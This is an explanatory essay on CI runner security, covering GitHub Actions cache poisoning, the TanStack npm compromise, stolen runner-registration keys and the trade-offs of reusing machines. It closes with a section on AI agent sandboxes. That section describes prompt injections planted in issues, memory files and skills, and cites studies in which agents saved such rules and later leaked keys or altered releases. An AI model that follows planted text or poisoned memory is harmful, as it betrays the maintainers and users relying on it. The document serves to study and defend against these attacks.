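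But an outsider can edit the workflow file to request a self-hosted runner, so the project has to enforce that choice elsewhere. adnanthekhan says a project can restrict a runner group to particular workflows or have the runner run a check before each job. In 2023 he described workflow restrictions as new and hard to configure. A project can also keep its self-hosted runners away from public repositories, and Khan and Stawinski advise against sharing runners between public and private repositories.

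### A cache can pass files between machines

Builds often download the same packages every time, so GitHub offers a cache that keeps these files between jobs, stored separately from the runner. A job saves files to GitHub's storage under a key, usually a name calculated from the project's list of packages, and a later job that calculates the same key gets the files back. The cache is useful to an attacker because it works just as well when every job has a new machine.

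*The Monsters in Your Build Cache* (Khan, 2024) describes how to use the cache to get from one workflow into another. Khan was building a tool to find workflows that ran outsiders' code with too many privileges, and it kept flagging one that had only a read-only token and no secrets. He first took this for a false alarm, since ordinary fork pull requests run under the same restrictions. But the job could write to the cache. By abusing how GitHub clears old entries, Khan could replace good files with malicious ones, which a more privileged workflow would later restore and run. He noted that this was "working as intended".

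An ordinary fork pull request can't affect the main branch's builds this way, because GitHub gives it a separate part of the cache. But outsiders could also trigger some workflows that ran in the context of the main branch, such as those that use pull_request_target or respond to comments. At that time, these workflows could write to the cache that the project's own builds used.

GitHub later stopped jobs from writing to the cache after they finish, so an attacker has to do everything while the job is running. Khan wrote in January 2025 that the core technique still worked, and about a year later he applied it to Angular, a popular web framework. His *Turning Almost Nothing into a Supply Chain Compromise of Angular* describes a workflow that inserted the name of a pull request's branch into a command, so anyone could run code by putting it in the branch name. The workflow had a read-only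 token and used no secrets, so its credentials were useless to an attacker, but the cache made the job dangerous.

### The TanStack compromise

Criminals used the cache in May 2026 against TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries for building web applications. TanStack's *Postmortem* (2026) gives a timeline.

1. On the morning of 11 May, the attacker opened a pull request from a fork. TanStack's ordinary tests didn't run, because they were waiting for a maintainer's approval that never came. But two workflows used pull_request_target, which doesn't need approval, and one of them fetched the fork's code and built it to measure its size.
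2. The attacker's code put malicious files among the packages that the job had downloaded. At 11:29 the job saved them to the cache, under the key that the release workflow would look for. Two minutes later the attacker made the pull request empty and closed it.
3. At 19:15 a maintainer merged somebody else's harmless fix, which started the release workflow. The job restored the malicious files and ran them during the build.
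4. The malicious code took a publishing credential from the memory of the runner application and used it to upload altered packages to npm. A second merge started the workflow again, and the same thing happened.

Between 19:20 and 19:26 the attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages. The attack relied on two jobs that ran nearly eight hours apart. The release job fetched the malicious files itself, so nothing had to stay on a machine between the jobs, and replacing the machine wouldn't have helped.

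TanStack doesn't say who owned the machines, but they were very probably GitHub's, since adnanthekhan estimates that the vast majority of workflows run on GitHub's machines. The PyTorch researchers stole credentials from a job on a GitHub-hosted machine. Both attacks would work the same way on any runner that starts clean.

TanStack had tried to build outsiders' code safely by running the build in a separate job with permissions that were meant to be read-only. But those permissions limit only the job token, and the runner writes to the cache with a different, internal token. TanStack concluded that the separation was "correct in spirit" but missed this.

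It had also avoided keeping a long-lived publishing key. With npm's trusted publishing, a project publishes using an identity token, which GitHub issues to a running job to prove which workflow the job belongs to, so there's no stored key to steal. This helped very little here, because the attacker's code was inside the one workflow that npm trusted. The malicious files had broken the tests, so the workflow's own publishing step never ran, but any code in the workflow could request an identity token and publish with it.

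When TanStack published its account, the team hadn't yet checked the logs to confirm that the job building the fork's code used the standard cache step. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), published within hours, describes the same chain of events but seems to draw on TanStack's own investigation, so it isn't independent confirmation.

The malicious packages then searched the computers that installed them, including CI machines, for cloud keys, GitHub tokens and login keys. A company could therefore lose credentials from its own fresh runners without having made any of TanStack's mistakes. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* confirms that the attack reached Grafana on the same day. But Mandiant, the security firm that investigated, found no evidence of tampering with the production code Grafana delivers to users.

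### Closing the cache route

GitHub has since changed two of its defaults in ways that would have blocked the attack on TanStack.

The first protection is version 7 of the checkout step, which refuses to fetch a fork's code in a pull_request_target workflow. TanStack's workflow fetched that code in one of the forms that version 7 rejects. In July GitHub added the refusal to older supported versions, but a workflow gets it automatically only if it is set to use the latest release of a major version. TanStack's workflow was set to use exactly version 6.0.2, so its maintainers would have had to upgrade by hand. Security advice generally favours specifying exact versions so that a project doesn't automatically receive malicious updates, but this also prevents it from automatically receiving protective ones.

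The refusal doesn't apply if the workflow fetches the fork's code with an ordinary Git command, or if a comment rather than a pull request starts the workflow. Maintainers can also turn it off, because some projects need a password to test outsiders' code.

GitHub's change to the cache is more general. *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) announced in June that workflows that people without write access can trigger may no longer write to the main branch's cache, though they can still read from it. If such a job tries to save to the cache, GitHub logs a warning and the job continues. With this rule in place at TanStack, the attacker's code would still have run, but the malicious files would have disappeared with the machine.

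GitHub decides whether a workflow may write to the cache based on the event that started it, regardless of what code it runs. Workflows started by a push to the main branch or by a schedule keep full access, so a malicious package installed by one of them can still poison the cache for the next release. An attacker with a stolen write token might also be able to manually start a workflow that has this access.

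Projects can also stop their release jobs from reading the cache. *Disable automatic caching for sensitive events* (Stillhammer, 2026) changed setup-uv, a ready-made step that installs a Python package manager, so that it no longer caches automatically when a workflow runs for a release, a new version tag, or pull_request_target. But it still caches automatically for pushes to a branch, and TanStack's release workflow started with a push to the main branch. A project that releases this way has to turn caching off itself. PyTorch's rule that release builds never use the shared cache covers every case.

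Artifacts, which are files that a workflow saves for people to download or for another workflow to use, create a similar problem. A project may test a fork pull request in a job without secrets, save the results as an artifact, and have a second, trusted workflow post them as a comment. This is sensible as long as the trusted workflow treats the artifact as text. If it runs a program from the artifact or pastes the artifact's contents into a command, the outsider's code gets the trusted workflow's credentials. The new checkout step won't catch this because it checks only the code it fetches itself.

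### Credentials that belong in the job

The malicious code in TanStack's release job took a credential that GitHub had correctly made available to that job. Running the job on a fresh machine can't prevent this, because the job needs the credential.

The owner can limit the secrets and permissions each job has. GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025) recommends making the default token read-only and using the ordinary pull-request trigger instead of pull_request_target for workflows that don't need secrets or extra permissions. Khan and Stawinski advise projects to separate testing from releasing and keep production secrets in deployment environments.

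For the lab, this might mean splitting the release into two jobs. The first would install packages, build the program and run the tests without access to the publishing key. The second would only upload the result, and it would be the only job that could get the key. Malicious code in the first job could no longer steal the key and use it for something else, but it could still alter the program before the second job uploaded it, so the split would do less to protect users than to protect the key.

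A deployment environment can also require a person to approve each release, which would have forced the TanStack attacker to wait for that approval. Branch rules protect less against pull_request_target than they appear to. Since the 2025 change, GitHub has checked those rules against the project's default branch when a pull_request_target workflow requests an environment's secrets, so an outsider can't influence the check through the choice of branch. But if the environment accepts jobs from the default branch, it also accepts that workflow, even if a maintainer has mistakenly written it to run a fork's code. The workflow would still need any approval the environment requires.

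### Containers that share a host

Khan writes that in the months after the attack on GitHub, he and Stawinski refined techniques for exploiting many kinds of self-hosted runner, "even ephemeral self-hosted runners using Actions Runner Controller" (ARC). He gives no details and says that most of their reports were confidential. They may have escaped from a container, reached an internal network, or used credentials that the job already had. His remark is good evidence that ARC alone doesn't make a runner safe, but it is little help in judging which weakness matters most.

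A job that escapes its container can bring back the danger of persistent runners. ARC deletes each runner's pod after one job, but the host underneath may run for months. By default, Kubernetes can put an outsider's job and a release job on the same host. If the outsider's code escapes and takes control of the host, it can read the release job's credentials while both jobs are running. It can also stay on the host and read the credentials of later jobs. Suppose the host runs 40 jobs a day in separate containers, with the same share of write tokens as in the earlier calculation. After five days, the outsider would again have had access to 50 write tokens, even though every runner was single-use.

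If jobs can access the host's Docker service, the outsider doesn't need to find a flaw. Owners are tempted to allow this access because many builds need Docker to make container images. A container started through that service can outlive the job, and GitHub doesn't track it, so ending the runner's registration doesn't stop it.

Owners can avoid this by not giving jobs the host's Docker service and by running release jobs on hosts that never take outsiders' code. A separate virtual machine for each job gives stronger protection, and the job can have its own Docker service inside it. If an owner keeps using containers on shared hosts, replacing the hosts regularly limits how long an escaped program can stay, but it doesn't protect the jobs that were running on the same host.

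### The credentials that create runners

Any system that creates single-use runners needs a credential to add them to GitHub. During a security test for a company, Vincent started with an ordinary developer's access and learned how useful such a credential is to an attacker. To explain the attack, he rebuilt the relevant parts in a lab copy with two repositories.

The first repository had a workflow that ran on a self-hosted runner whenever somebody commented on a pull request. Like the workflow at Angular, it inserted the branch's name into a command, so Vincent could run code on the runner, where he found a GitHub App's private key in the environment variables. The App's only permission was to manage the organisation's self-hosted runners.

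GitHub recommends giving ARC roughly this access instead of a personal access token with full administrative rights. But Vincent could still use the key to obtain a registration token for the whole organisation and connect his own machine. He labelled it "ubuntu-latest", which projects normally use to request one of GitHub's Linux machines. GitHub then sent his machine jobs meant for GitHub's own.

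One of these came from the second repository, which contained a workflow for setting up the company's cloud systems and had never used a self-hosted runner. Its main branch required a second person to review every change, but Vincent didn't need to change anything. He waited for a legitimate developer to push code, and GitHub sent him the job with a cloud key, a login key and the job token.

Vincent doesn't say whether the first runner was persistent, but this wouldn't have made much difference, because destroying a runner doesn't cancel a key that a job has already copied from it.

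Just-in-time registration addresses this if the owner keeps the key on a separate controller. The controller also needs its own host. If it shares one with the runner pods, an outsider who escapes from a pod may find the key there.

Owners should also check their list of runners for ones they didn't create, especially self-hosted runners with labels that normally belong to GitHub's machines. The jobs may give little warning. Vincent's tool collected each job's secrets and then reported an error to GitHub, so the developer would have seen a failed job with no sign that a stranger's machine had taken it. An owner who finds such a runner has to replace the secrets of every job it received and the key that created it, since the thief could otherwise use that key to add another runner.

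## Why do teams still reuse runners?

A team that gives every job a fresh machine has to wait while each machine starts and downloads again whatever the last job downloaded. It also needs enough hardware to keep replacing machines and someone to run the software that replaces them. PyTorch, for example, reused its GPU machines because it was short of them. Whether reuse is worth the risk depends partly on how much time, hardware and labor it saves, which few people have measured.

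### Waiting for a machine to start

A fresh machine's start-up time depends heavily on how much preparation its owner has done. Depot's *Making EC2 boot time 8x faster* reports that the company cut the start-up time of an AWS virtual machine from 40 seconds to 5. Depot sells fast builds, so it had more reason than most teams to do that engineering.

Other measurements come from outside CI. *sAirflow* (2024) tested software that schedules data-processing tasks, with AWS starting a new container for each task. The containers typically took 60 to 90 seconds to provision and another 30 to start, even at the smallest size available. *AOS-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents, timed the environment set-up for each of 1,750 trials. The median was 201 seconds, and a tenth of the trials took 366 seconds or more. This set-up probably includes installing software as well as starting a container, so it's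 closer to the full delay a CI job would face.

The table adds these delays to a job that does six minutes of work on a persistent runner and to one that does 40.

| Measured delay | Added to a 6-minute job | Added to a 40-minute job |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds (virtual machine tuned by Depot) | 1% | 0.2% |
| 40 seconds (the same machine before tuning) | 11% | 2% |
| 90–120 seconds (container in *sAirflow*) | 25–33% | 4–5% |
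| 201 seconds (median set-up in *AOS-Bench*) | 56% | 8% |
| 366 seconds (slow set-up in *AOS-Bench*) | 102% | 15% |

A developer would probably never notice a five-second delay, but would certainly notice if a six-minute test took twelve minutes. Teams with many short jobs therefore have the strongest reason to reuse machines or spend time preparing a good image.

A team can also hide the start-up time by keeping a small pool of machines started and waiting, as Blip does. But the team pays for the idle machines, and each job still has to download anything that isn't in the image.

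### Repeated downloads

A persistent runner already has the packages that earlier jobs downloaded. *The Promise and Reality of Continuous Integration Caching* (Ghaleb, da Costa and Zou, 2026) gives some idea of how much time this can save, although it covers caches rather than reused disks. The study analysed 513,384 builds from 1,279 projects on Travis CI, another CI service. Among the projects where the effect of turning on the cache could be modelled, builds became significantly shorter in 33% and significantly longer in 17%, with no significant change in the other half.

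Some projects had also added code and tests, which could have hidden any time saved by caching. But builds in the study spent most of their time compiling and testing, which a package cache does little to shorten. Installing the packages that weren't in the cache took a median of only 8.5 seconds.

These were Ruby and Java projects, and the data end in August 2016. An AI project today may need a model file far larger than all of their packages. A 100-gigabyte file takes more than 13 minutes to download over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, more than twice as long as the six-minute job. GitHub includes 10 gigabytes of cache per repository and charges $0.07 a month for each additional gigabyte, so caching the file would cost about $6 a month, but every fresh machine would still have to download it.

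The owner can instead put large files in the machine's image, or on a separate disk that jobs can read but not change. The restriction has to be enforced from outside the job, because jobs that run as administrator directly on the server that holds the disk can remove it. If a host attaches the disk to each virtual machine as read-only, a malicious job can't alter a model stored there before the next job uses it.

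Leftover files also cause problems. Ghaleb and colleagues found out-of-date files in the caches of 27% of projects, and Travis CI's team advised people to clear their caches regularly. Files left on a persistent runner's disk can go out of date in the same way.

### Macs, graphics processors and test devices

iPhone apps have to be built on macOS, which makes their CI expensive. GitHub charges $0.062 a minute for a standard macOS runner and $0.006 for a standard Linux one. Once the free allowance has run out, a 20-minute job in a private repository costs $1.24 on macOS and $0.12 on Linux.

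Wiping a rented Mac after every job is impractical. Depot explains that Apple's licence requires providers to lease Macs for at least 24 hours and allows only two virtual copies of macOS on each machine. When a customer stops a rented Mac, AWS erases its internal disk and updates its firmware, the software built into its hardware. According to AWS's *Stop or terminate your Amazon EC2 Mac instance*, this can take up to 50 minutes on an Intel Mac, or three hours if the firmware needs updating, and up to four and a half hours on a Mac with Apple's own chips. If every wipe took four and a half hours, a Mac could run about five 20-minute jobs a day, compared with 72 if it never stopped.

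The Guardian moved its iPhone app's CI from GitHub's machines to an unused Mac mini in its office. The team compared the 99 days before the move with the 99 days after, and reported that unit tests ran 50% faster and uploads of finished builds 60% faster. Its monthly bill fell by about £400. These figures combine the effects of owning the machine, having a faster one and reusing it. The team would have kept most of the £400 saving even if it had started a fresh virtual machine on the same Mac for each job.

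But a fresh virtual machine for each job would have meant running fewer jobs at once. The Guardian has four runners on its Mac, and Apple's limit would allow only two virtual machines. The team reused its runners instead and accepted leftover data from earlier jobs. At first, old data stayed on the disk, and failed jobs left entries in the keychain, where macOS stores passwords and signing certificates. The team noticed because this made later jobs fail. A malicious job on such a machine might not need to wait for another job's credentials, because an earlier job could have left some behind.

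For GPU runners, the main difficulty is getting another machine. An owner who returns a rented machine after each job may find none available for the next, and an owner with a single physical server, like the university lab, has no replacement. Published measurements of how long GPU runners take to replace are hard to find, so PyTorch's shortage of machines is better evidence here than any timing.

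Test devices are even harder to keep clean between jobs. If a company tests its app on a real phone connected to a runner, it can destroy the runner after every job, but the next job will use the same phone, with any app or setting the last job left on it. The company would have to reset the phone as well.

### Running the autoscaler

A persistent runner takes a few minutes to set up, but an autoscaler is another service that somebody has to maintain. They have to update the image, protect the credential that creates runners, and find out why a machine didn't start. GitHub promoted its Scale Set Client as a way to avoid "the complexity of Kubernetes", and said it was investing in autoscaling "beyond just Linux containers". Teams with Windows machines or Macs had fewer ready-made options.

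Persistent runners also need maintenance, though it's easier to overlook when deciding to install one. The Guardian's team has to clear out old tools, watch the disk space and restart the Mac by hand if it crashes. It recommends one powerful machine instead of several small ones, because then there's only one to maintain. Maintaining one machine by hand is probably less work than running an autoscaler, but a company with fifty would soon find it more work.

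### GitHub's charge for self-hosted runners

GitHub's planned charge of $0.002 a minute for self-hosted runners in private repositories didn't take effect in March 2026. GitHub (2025) postponed it to "re-evaluate our approach" and gave no new date. The original announcement still appears below the postponement, so readers could conclude that the charge had begun. GitHub's billing documentation still listed self-hosted runners as free in 2026. Unwin (2026), in *GitHub Actions pricing in 2026*, checked the documentation on 15 November and found the same, though he was writing for a company that sells runners.

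The charge would hardly have affected the choice between persistent and fresh machines, because it would have applied to both. Two minutes of extra downloads on a fresh machine would have added $0.004 to each job, or just under $5 a month at 40 jobs a day.

### What teams do instead

Teams that keep persistent runners usually add other protections. Some of these protections stop the first malicious job from reaching the runner, some limit what the job can steal, and some only help the owner find the job.

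| Control | Stops the first malicious job? | Limits the loss? | Detects the attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval for every outside contributor | Yes, if the reviewer notices | No | Only at review |
| Runner group tied to named workflows | Often | Yes, by keeping other workflows off the runner | No |
| Separate runners for untrusted tests and releases | No | Yes | No |
| Clean-up scripts | No | A little | No |
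| Monitoring | No | Only if the owner acts quickly | Yes |

Requiring approval for every outside contributor would have kept Khan from using a typo fix to get onto GitHub's machines. But maintainers have to spend time on every outside contribution, and approval doesn't stop a malicious package that an approved job installs or an attacker who has stolen a member's account.

Administrators can now limit a runner group to named workflows, down to a particular version of a workflow's file, and GitHub enforces the limit without anyone having to notice a problem. GitHub introduced this because many organisations kept secrets on the runners they used to release software, and any workflow in the repository could use those runners, even one that only labelled bug reports. If an outsider edits a workflow to request the runner, GitHub refuses because the edited file isn't on the list.

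Approving a workflow that builds whatever code its caller supplies can weaken this protection. GitHub lets other workflows use the runners by calling the approved one, so an outsider could presumably call it and get malicious code onto the runner. The approved workflow should therefore check which branch it is running for, or avoid running the caller's code.

Separate runners limit what a malicious job can steal if it gets in. If the owner sends the ten daily jobs that have write tokens to a different machine, a malicious program gets none of the 50 write tokens in the earlier calculation, though it can still collect the 150 read-only ones. The owner has to enforce the separation with a runner group and also give the two machines separate network access, since the program may otherwise be able to reach one from the other.

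The university lab could do this without buying anything. Its nightly speed test needs the graphics card, but its release job probably doesn't. The lab could move the release job to one of GitHub's free machines and leave the speed test on its own server with a read-only token. An outsider who got onto the server could still falsify the speed test, use the graphics card or explore the university's network, but the publishing key would never be there.

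Clean-up scripts are good at preventing accidents. The Guardian's team deletes old build folders and keychain entries so that one job doesn't break the next. But these scripts, like GitHub's own clean-up, don't reliably protect against a malicious job on the same machine.

Monitoring helps only after an attack has begun, and the first token will probably have been stolen before anybody reads the alert. A quick response still limits the loss, since an owner who finds the program and rebuilds the machine within a day loses about as many tokens as one who wipes it every night. Monitoring can also miss an attack. For example, a monitor looking for connections to unfamiliar servers might have missed Khan's second runner.

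### Restoring the disk between jobs

An owner who can't replace a machine may still be able to replace its disk. AWS (2023) added this option for rented Macs and has suggested using it at the end of a CI build. The owner asks AWS to swap the disk that holds the operating system for a new one made from a clean image. AWS's *How can I replace or restore the root volume* explains that the machine restarts during the swap, which erases its memory. The swap would remove the altered compiler, the scheduled task and the login key, and the restart would stop any program the job had left running.

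Replacing the root volume avoids the long wipe on a Mac. It also helps when hardware is scarce, because the owner keeps the machine. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Auto Scaling now supports root volume replacement through instance refresh* (2025) announced support for the method across whole groups of machines and recommended it particularly for Macs and graphics machines.

AWS also keeps the old disk, so an investigator can examine it later, which wiping the machine would prevent.

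But according to AWS, replacing the system disk leaves the machine's local data, network settings and instance profile in place. Local data might include a second disk of model files or build results, where a malicious job could leave a file for a later one to run. The instance profile determines what the machine may do in the owner's cloud account, so each job gets the same permissions as the last, and replacing the disk doesn't fix permissions that are too broad.

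The swap doesn't touch firmware either. In 2019, according to Threatpost, researchers at the security company Eclypsium rented a physical server from IBM, changed the firmware of the small controller that administrators use to manage the server remotely, and added a user account to the controller. They returned the server, then rented from another account until they got the same machine. IBM's cleaning process had removed the extra user but not the firmware change.

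Malicious software in that controller could spy on everyone who used the server afterwards. The Register (2019) noted that Eclypsium sells protection against such attacks, and IBM may well have changed its process since. Tampering with firmware also takes much more skill than altering a compiler. Most owners of persistent runners would gain more from restoring the disk than from worrying about firmware, but a project that runs strangers' code directly on a physical server can't rule out a firmware attack.

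The owner still needs a single-use registration, or GitHub could send the machine another job just before the swap. The instruction to restore also has to come from a different machine that a malicious job can't reach.

A team that finds even this too slow can restore the disk only when the machine switches from one kind of job to another. For example, if a runner does 30 tests of outsiders' code and 10 trusted jobs a day, and each restoration takes three minutes, restoring after every job would take two hours a day. If the team ran the outsiders' tests by day and the trusted jobs at night, it would need only two restorations, or six minutes. The evening restoration would remove anything the outsiders' code had left behind, and the morning one would remove any credentials left by the trusted jobs. Releases would have to wait until night, and a malicious package installed by one trusted job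 could still affect later jobs that night.

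## Does the argument carry over to AI agents' sandboxes?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it do things like run commands, edit files and read web pages until it finishes a task. It often works in a sandbox, an isolated container or virtual machine. As with a CI runner, keeping the sandbox between tasks can save time, because the next task starts with the code and packages already in place.

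The case against reusing runners has four premises:

1. An adversary can influence an earlier job.
2. That job can leave something on the machine.
3. A later job on the same machine has credentials or authority worth taking.
4. Destroying the machine removes whatever the earlier job left.

All four can hold for an agent's sandbox, but agents differ from CI jobs in what influences them, what they leave behind and where they keep it.

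### A bug report and a release

Suppose the university lab starts using a coding agent and keeps one sandbox for all the agent's work. On Monday, a maintainer asks the agent to fix a bug that a stranger described in an issue, a public report on the project's GitHub page. The bug is real, but the maintainer doesn't notice that the issue also contains an instruction for the agent to record in its project notes that every release needs a certain extra package.

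This is a prompt injection, text that somebody plants where a language model will read it, hoping that the model will follow it. The agent fixes the bug and adds the rule to a notes file in the sandbox.

On Thursday, the maintainer starts a new conversation, gives the agent the publishing key and asks it to prepare a release. The agent no longer has Monday's conversation, but it reads its notes, finds the rule and includes the package. The stranger controls that package, so everyone who installs the release runs the stranger's code.

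No program had to keep running from Monday to Thursday, so a clean-up like GitHub's would have had nothing to stop. The stranger didn't need to see the publishing key either, because the agent used it for them. If the lab had destroyed the sandbox on Monday evening, it would have destroyed the notes too.

### Anyone who can write can reach the agent

An outsider has to open a pull request, and perhaps wait for approval, to run code on the lab's server, but can influence the lab's agent just by writing something the agent will read. GitHub's approval setting controls workflow runs, so it doesn't stop the agent from reading an issue. Emails, web pages and shared documents can also contain instructions, and reading them is much of what people want an agent for.

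The outsider's influence over an agent is less certain than over a runner, though, because a runner executes whatever code a job contains, while a model may ignore the planted text. *AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed planted instructions at most 1% of the time on an older set of test attacks. On the paper's own newer attacks, which tried to plant lasting instructions in the open-source assistant OpenClaw, the rates were 65% and 62%.

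Those higher rates partly reflect how the researchers chose the attacks. They had DeepSeek-V4-Pro write the attacks and kept those that worked in a trial run against OpenClaw using the same model. Only about a fifth of the attempts to plant text passed. The 65% is therefore a fair guide to what a patient attacker could achieve, but a malicious web page written without testing would probably succeed much less often.

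Even a 1% success rate may be enough for an attacker, because planting text takes little effort. If agents read 100 pages with planted text and each page has an independent 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

An agent that tidies the lab's own code and reads nothing from outside can't pick up a stranger's instructions. If every task in the sandbox is like that, the case for destroying the sandbox is much weaker. But a reused sandbox can still carry an agent's bad habits into later tasks. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) tests whether an agent that is too quick to agree with its user saves this behaviour in its files and repeats it in a fresh chat, with no attacker involved.

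### Notes can do the work of a hidden program

On a runner, a leftover file does nothing until a program uses it, so an attacker might alter the compiler or schedule a task. The same methods work in an agent's sandbox because the agent runs commands there. But an agent also acts on ordinary sentences, so an attacker may only need to leave a sentence in a file the agent reads.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) explains why. A language model receives the user's request, the web pages it has read and its saved notes as one sequence of text. It can't reliably distinguish instructions from information, or identify where each part came from. Once a stranger's sentence is in the agent's notes, it looks like something the agent learned from its user.

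*APEX-Harm* (2026) gives an example from a single session. GLM 5.3 Flash was asked to review a statistical analysis of power cuts. A note in its workspace contained an instruction to first write the project's passphrase in a shared folder. The model did so, then completed the review successfully. Attacks of this type worked on GLM 5.3 Flash 67% of the time. In a reused sandbox, an earlier task could have left the note.

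Dash and colleagues describe four ways in which agents save text for later:

- An agent may obey an explicit request to remember something.
- It may have a standing instruction to save anything that seems useful.
- It may summarise a long conversation that no longer fits in the text the model can process at once.
- It may turn a completed task into a procedure that it can reuse.

Only the explicit request has to look like a command. An attacker can get a false statement into a summary by repeating it in several places, because the model treats repetition as a sign of importance. A saved procedure can be especially hard to remove, because some agents improve their procedures after each use and may add new steps around the harmful one.

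Coding agents also read certain files automatically when a session starts, such as CLAUDE.md for Anthropic's Claude Code and AGENTS.md for OpenAI's Codex. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), a skill, an add-on that gives an agent new abilities, can write into these files, and the entry usually stays after the user removes the skill. The agent cannot tell whether the user or the skill wrote it.

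Settings files can also hold commands. The same paper describes a flaw that the security company Check Point found in Claude Code. A malicious repository could make the agent run commands at startup, before asking the user whether to trust the repository. Such commands are much like the Git hook that a malicious job can leave on a runner.

### Experiments on later sessions

Dash and colleagues list demonstrations from 2025 against Google's Gemini and Amazon Bedrock, a service for building AI applications. In 2026, several groups measured how often text from one session changes what an agent does in another.

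In *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to a reused sandbox. They gave an agent a malicious input that could lead it to save something, then deleted the conversation, kept the sandbox and started a new session with an innocent request. They ran 486 cases on shopping, travel and finance tasks, using five models.

In *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026) hid rules in the middle of quiz questions that the user asked the agent to answer. One rule told the agent to invite a stranger's email address whenever it created a calendar event. In a later session, the user asked for an ordinary calendar event, and the researchers checked whether the agent invited the stranger.

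Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) compared five agent memory systems in *MemoryDojo*. These systems store information between sessions and add it to the model's input when it seems relevant. They planted text in one tool result, such as a document the agent had opened, and followed the agent through the rest of a sequence of up to 60 tasks. Each task began with a fresh conversation, but the agent kept its memory system.

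| Experiment | Agent | How often the planted text got into saved state | Effect later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Similar to OpenClaw; five models | 77% | Changed the later session in 42% of all cases |
| Huang and colleagues | Claude Code; DeepSeek and Qwen models | 67% | Leaked information in 82% of later trials |
| Huang and colleagues | OpenClaw; same models | 74% | Leaked information in 56% of later trials |
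| Li and colleagues | Claude Code; Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27% | Caused harm in 22% of cases that began with the text in place |
| Li and colleagues | Codex; GPT-5.4 | 65% | Caused harm in 65% of cases that began with the text in place |
| Yang and colleagues | Five memory systems; GPT-5.6 Luna | 61–99% | Changed 8–21% of all later tasks |

The last column can't be read as a ranking, because the experiments count different things. Yang and colleagues include every later task, even those where the planted text was irrelevant, while Huang and colleagues chose a later task that matched the rule. Both results support the conclusion that planted text can affect a conversation the attacker never took part in.

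*Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that models retrieved the planted memory 94–98% of the time when a later request to act was close to the attacker's goal, but only 13–18% of the time when it wasn't. This suits an attacker who wants to alter the lab's releases, since a planted rule about releases is relevant exactly when the agent has the publishing key.

Where the text is stored also matters. Xie and colleagues found that text in a file the agent loads automatically always reached the later session, while text the agent had to search for did so about half the time. They also found that planted facts changed the agent's behaviour in 74% of cases, while attempts to change its preferences worked in 7%. At the lab, a false statement that releases now go to a new server might therefore work more often than an instruction to prefer one.

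Planted text can also spread. When an agent in Yang and colleagues' experiment acted on the text, the memory system recorded the agent's actions, which could create new entries containing the attacker's instruction. Deleting the original entry would then leave the copies in place.

The effect can also fade. When Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with about 50 ordinary conversations, the planted text changed at most 5% of later tasks, and with one memory system it changed none. But with the worst-affected system, it changed at least one later task in 45% of the sequences. Huang and colleagues found no consistent decline after up to five harmless sessions, although the success rate of one attack on OpenClaw, which copied the user's emails to a stranger, fell from 37% to 10%.

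### When the agent notices

*Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) tested agents whose files already contained malicious rules. Each test ran ten times in a workspace built for a fictional software engineer. One rule told the agent that every new Python file must include code to read and print the engineer's private login key, supposedly as part of a licence check. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed this rule in eight of ten trials, GPT-5.2 in three, and the stronger Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in none.

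The stronger models did follow a less obvious rule. When the project's notes called for an old version of a software package with known security flaws, Opus 4.7 installed it in nine trials and GPT-5.5 in eight. The request looked like a normal project requirement, as the extra package would at the lab.

A malicious rule can stay in the file even when the agent refuses to follow it. In a longer version of the experiment, Opus 4.7 refused to leak the key in every session, but the rule was still there at the end of every trial, and a later session with a weaker model could have followed it. The two OpenAI models usually deleted the rule about the key, and sometimes wrote a safety rule in its place. But GPT-5.2 didn't recognise the package rule as malicious, and in one case moved it from the notes into AGENTS.md, which the agent trusts more.

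An agent's own work can also make it less careful in a later session. Haiku 4.5 added the key-reading code in 60% of first sessions and in all second sessions. Gadgil and colleagues think this was because the agent found the code already in a project file in the second session and treated it as normal practice.

They had little success in their early attempts to make agents overwrite their memory files using text from outside, which seems to contradict the high rates in the table. Some of the difference probably comes from the models and the attacks. Huang and colleagues ran Claude Code with DeepSeek and Qwen models instead of Anthropic's, and Li and colleagues used attacks they had selected because they worked. Leading companies' models may still be vulnerable. *Hidden in Memory* reports that its attack planted a memory in 24 of 25 cases on both ChatGPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, though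 these were assistants with built-in memory rather than coding agents editing files.

### Defences that look for malicious text

Huang and colleagues tested a reminder, placed before and after the user's request, that told the agent not to save rules from outside sources without asking. With the reminder, the share of rules that Claude Code saved fell from 66% to 2% for images and from 83% to 7% for PDFs, but only from 97% to 84% for plain text. The reminder also told the agent to ask before sharing information because of a saved rule, but it made almost no difference if the rule was already in memory.

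Xie and colleagues tested four prompt-injection detectors. The best one caught 15% of the attacks in the session that introduced them and 36% when the injected text reappeared later. Li and colleagues tested agents designed for security. The strictest, SeClaw, let attackers plant text in 13% of cases, compared with 66% for OpenClaw. But SeClaw completed 53% of its ordinary tasks in those tests, while OpenClaw completed 79%.

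These results strengthen the case for destroying a sandbox, because that removes malicious notes without anyone having to recognise the attack. But it also removes useful notes, and people often keep an agent's memory because they want the agent to learn from earlier work.

### When every task has the same authority

An attacker who compromises a persistent runner has a reason to wait, because later jobs may have better credentials. An agent's tasks often all have the same access. For example, someone who uses a coding agent for their own projects may log it in to GitHub once, and it then has the same access whether it is reading a stranger's bug report or preparing a release. If the agent follows malicious instructions in the bug report, it can misuse that access immediately. Running each task on a fresh machine doesn't prevent this, just as it doesn't protect a badly written pull_request_target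 workflow.

In the earlier calculation, a persistent runner exposed 50 write tokens in five days and fresh machines exposed none. An agent that always uses the same GitHub token exposes that one token whether its sandbox is persistent or fresh, so reusing the sandbox adds much less risk than reusing a CI runner does.

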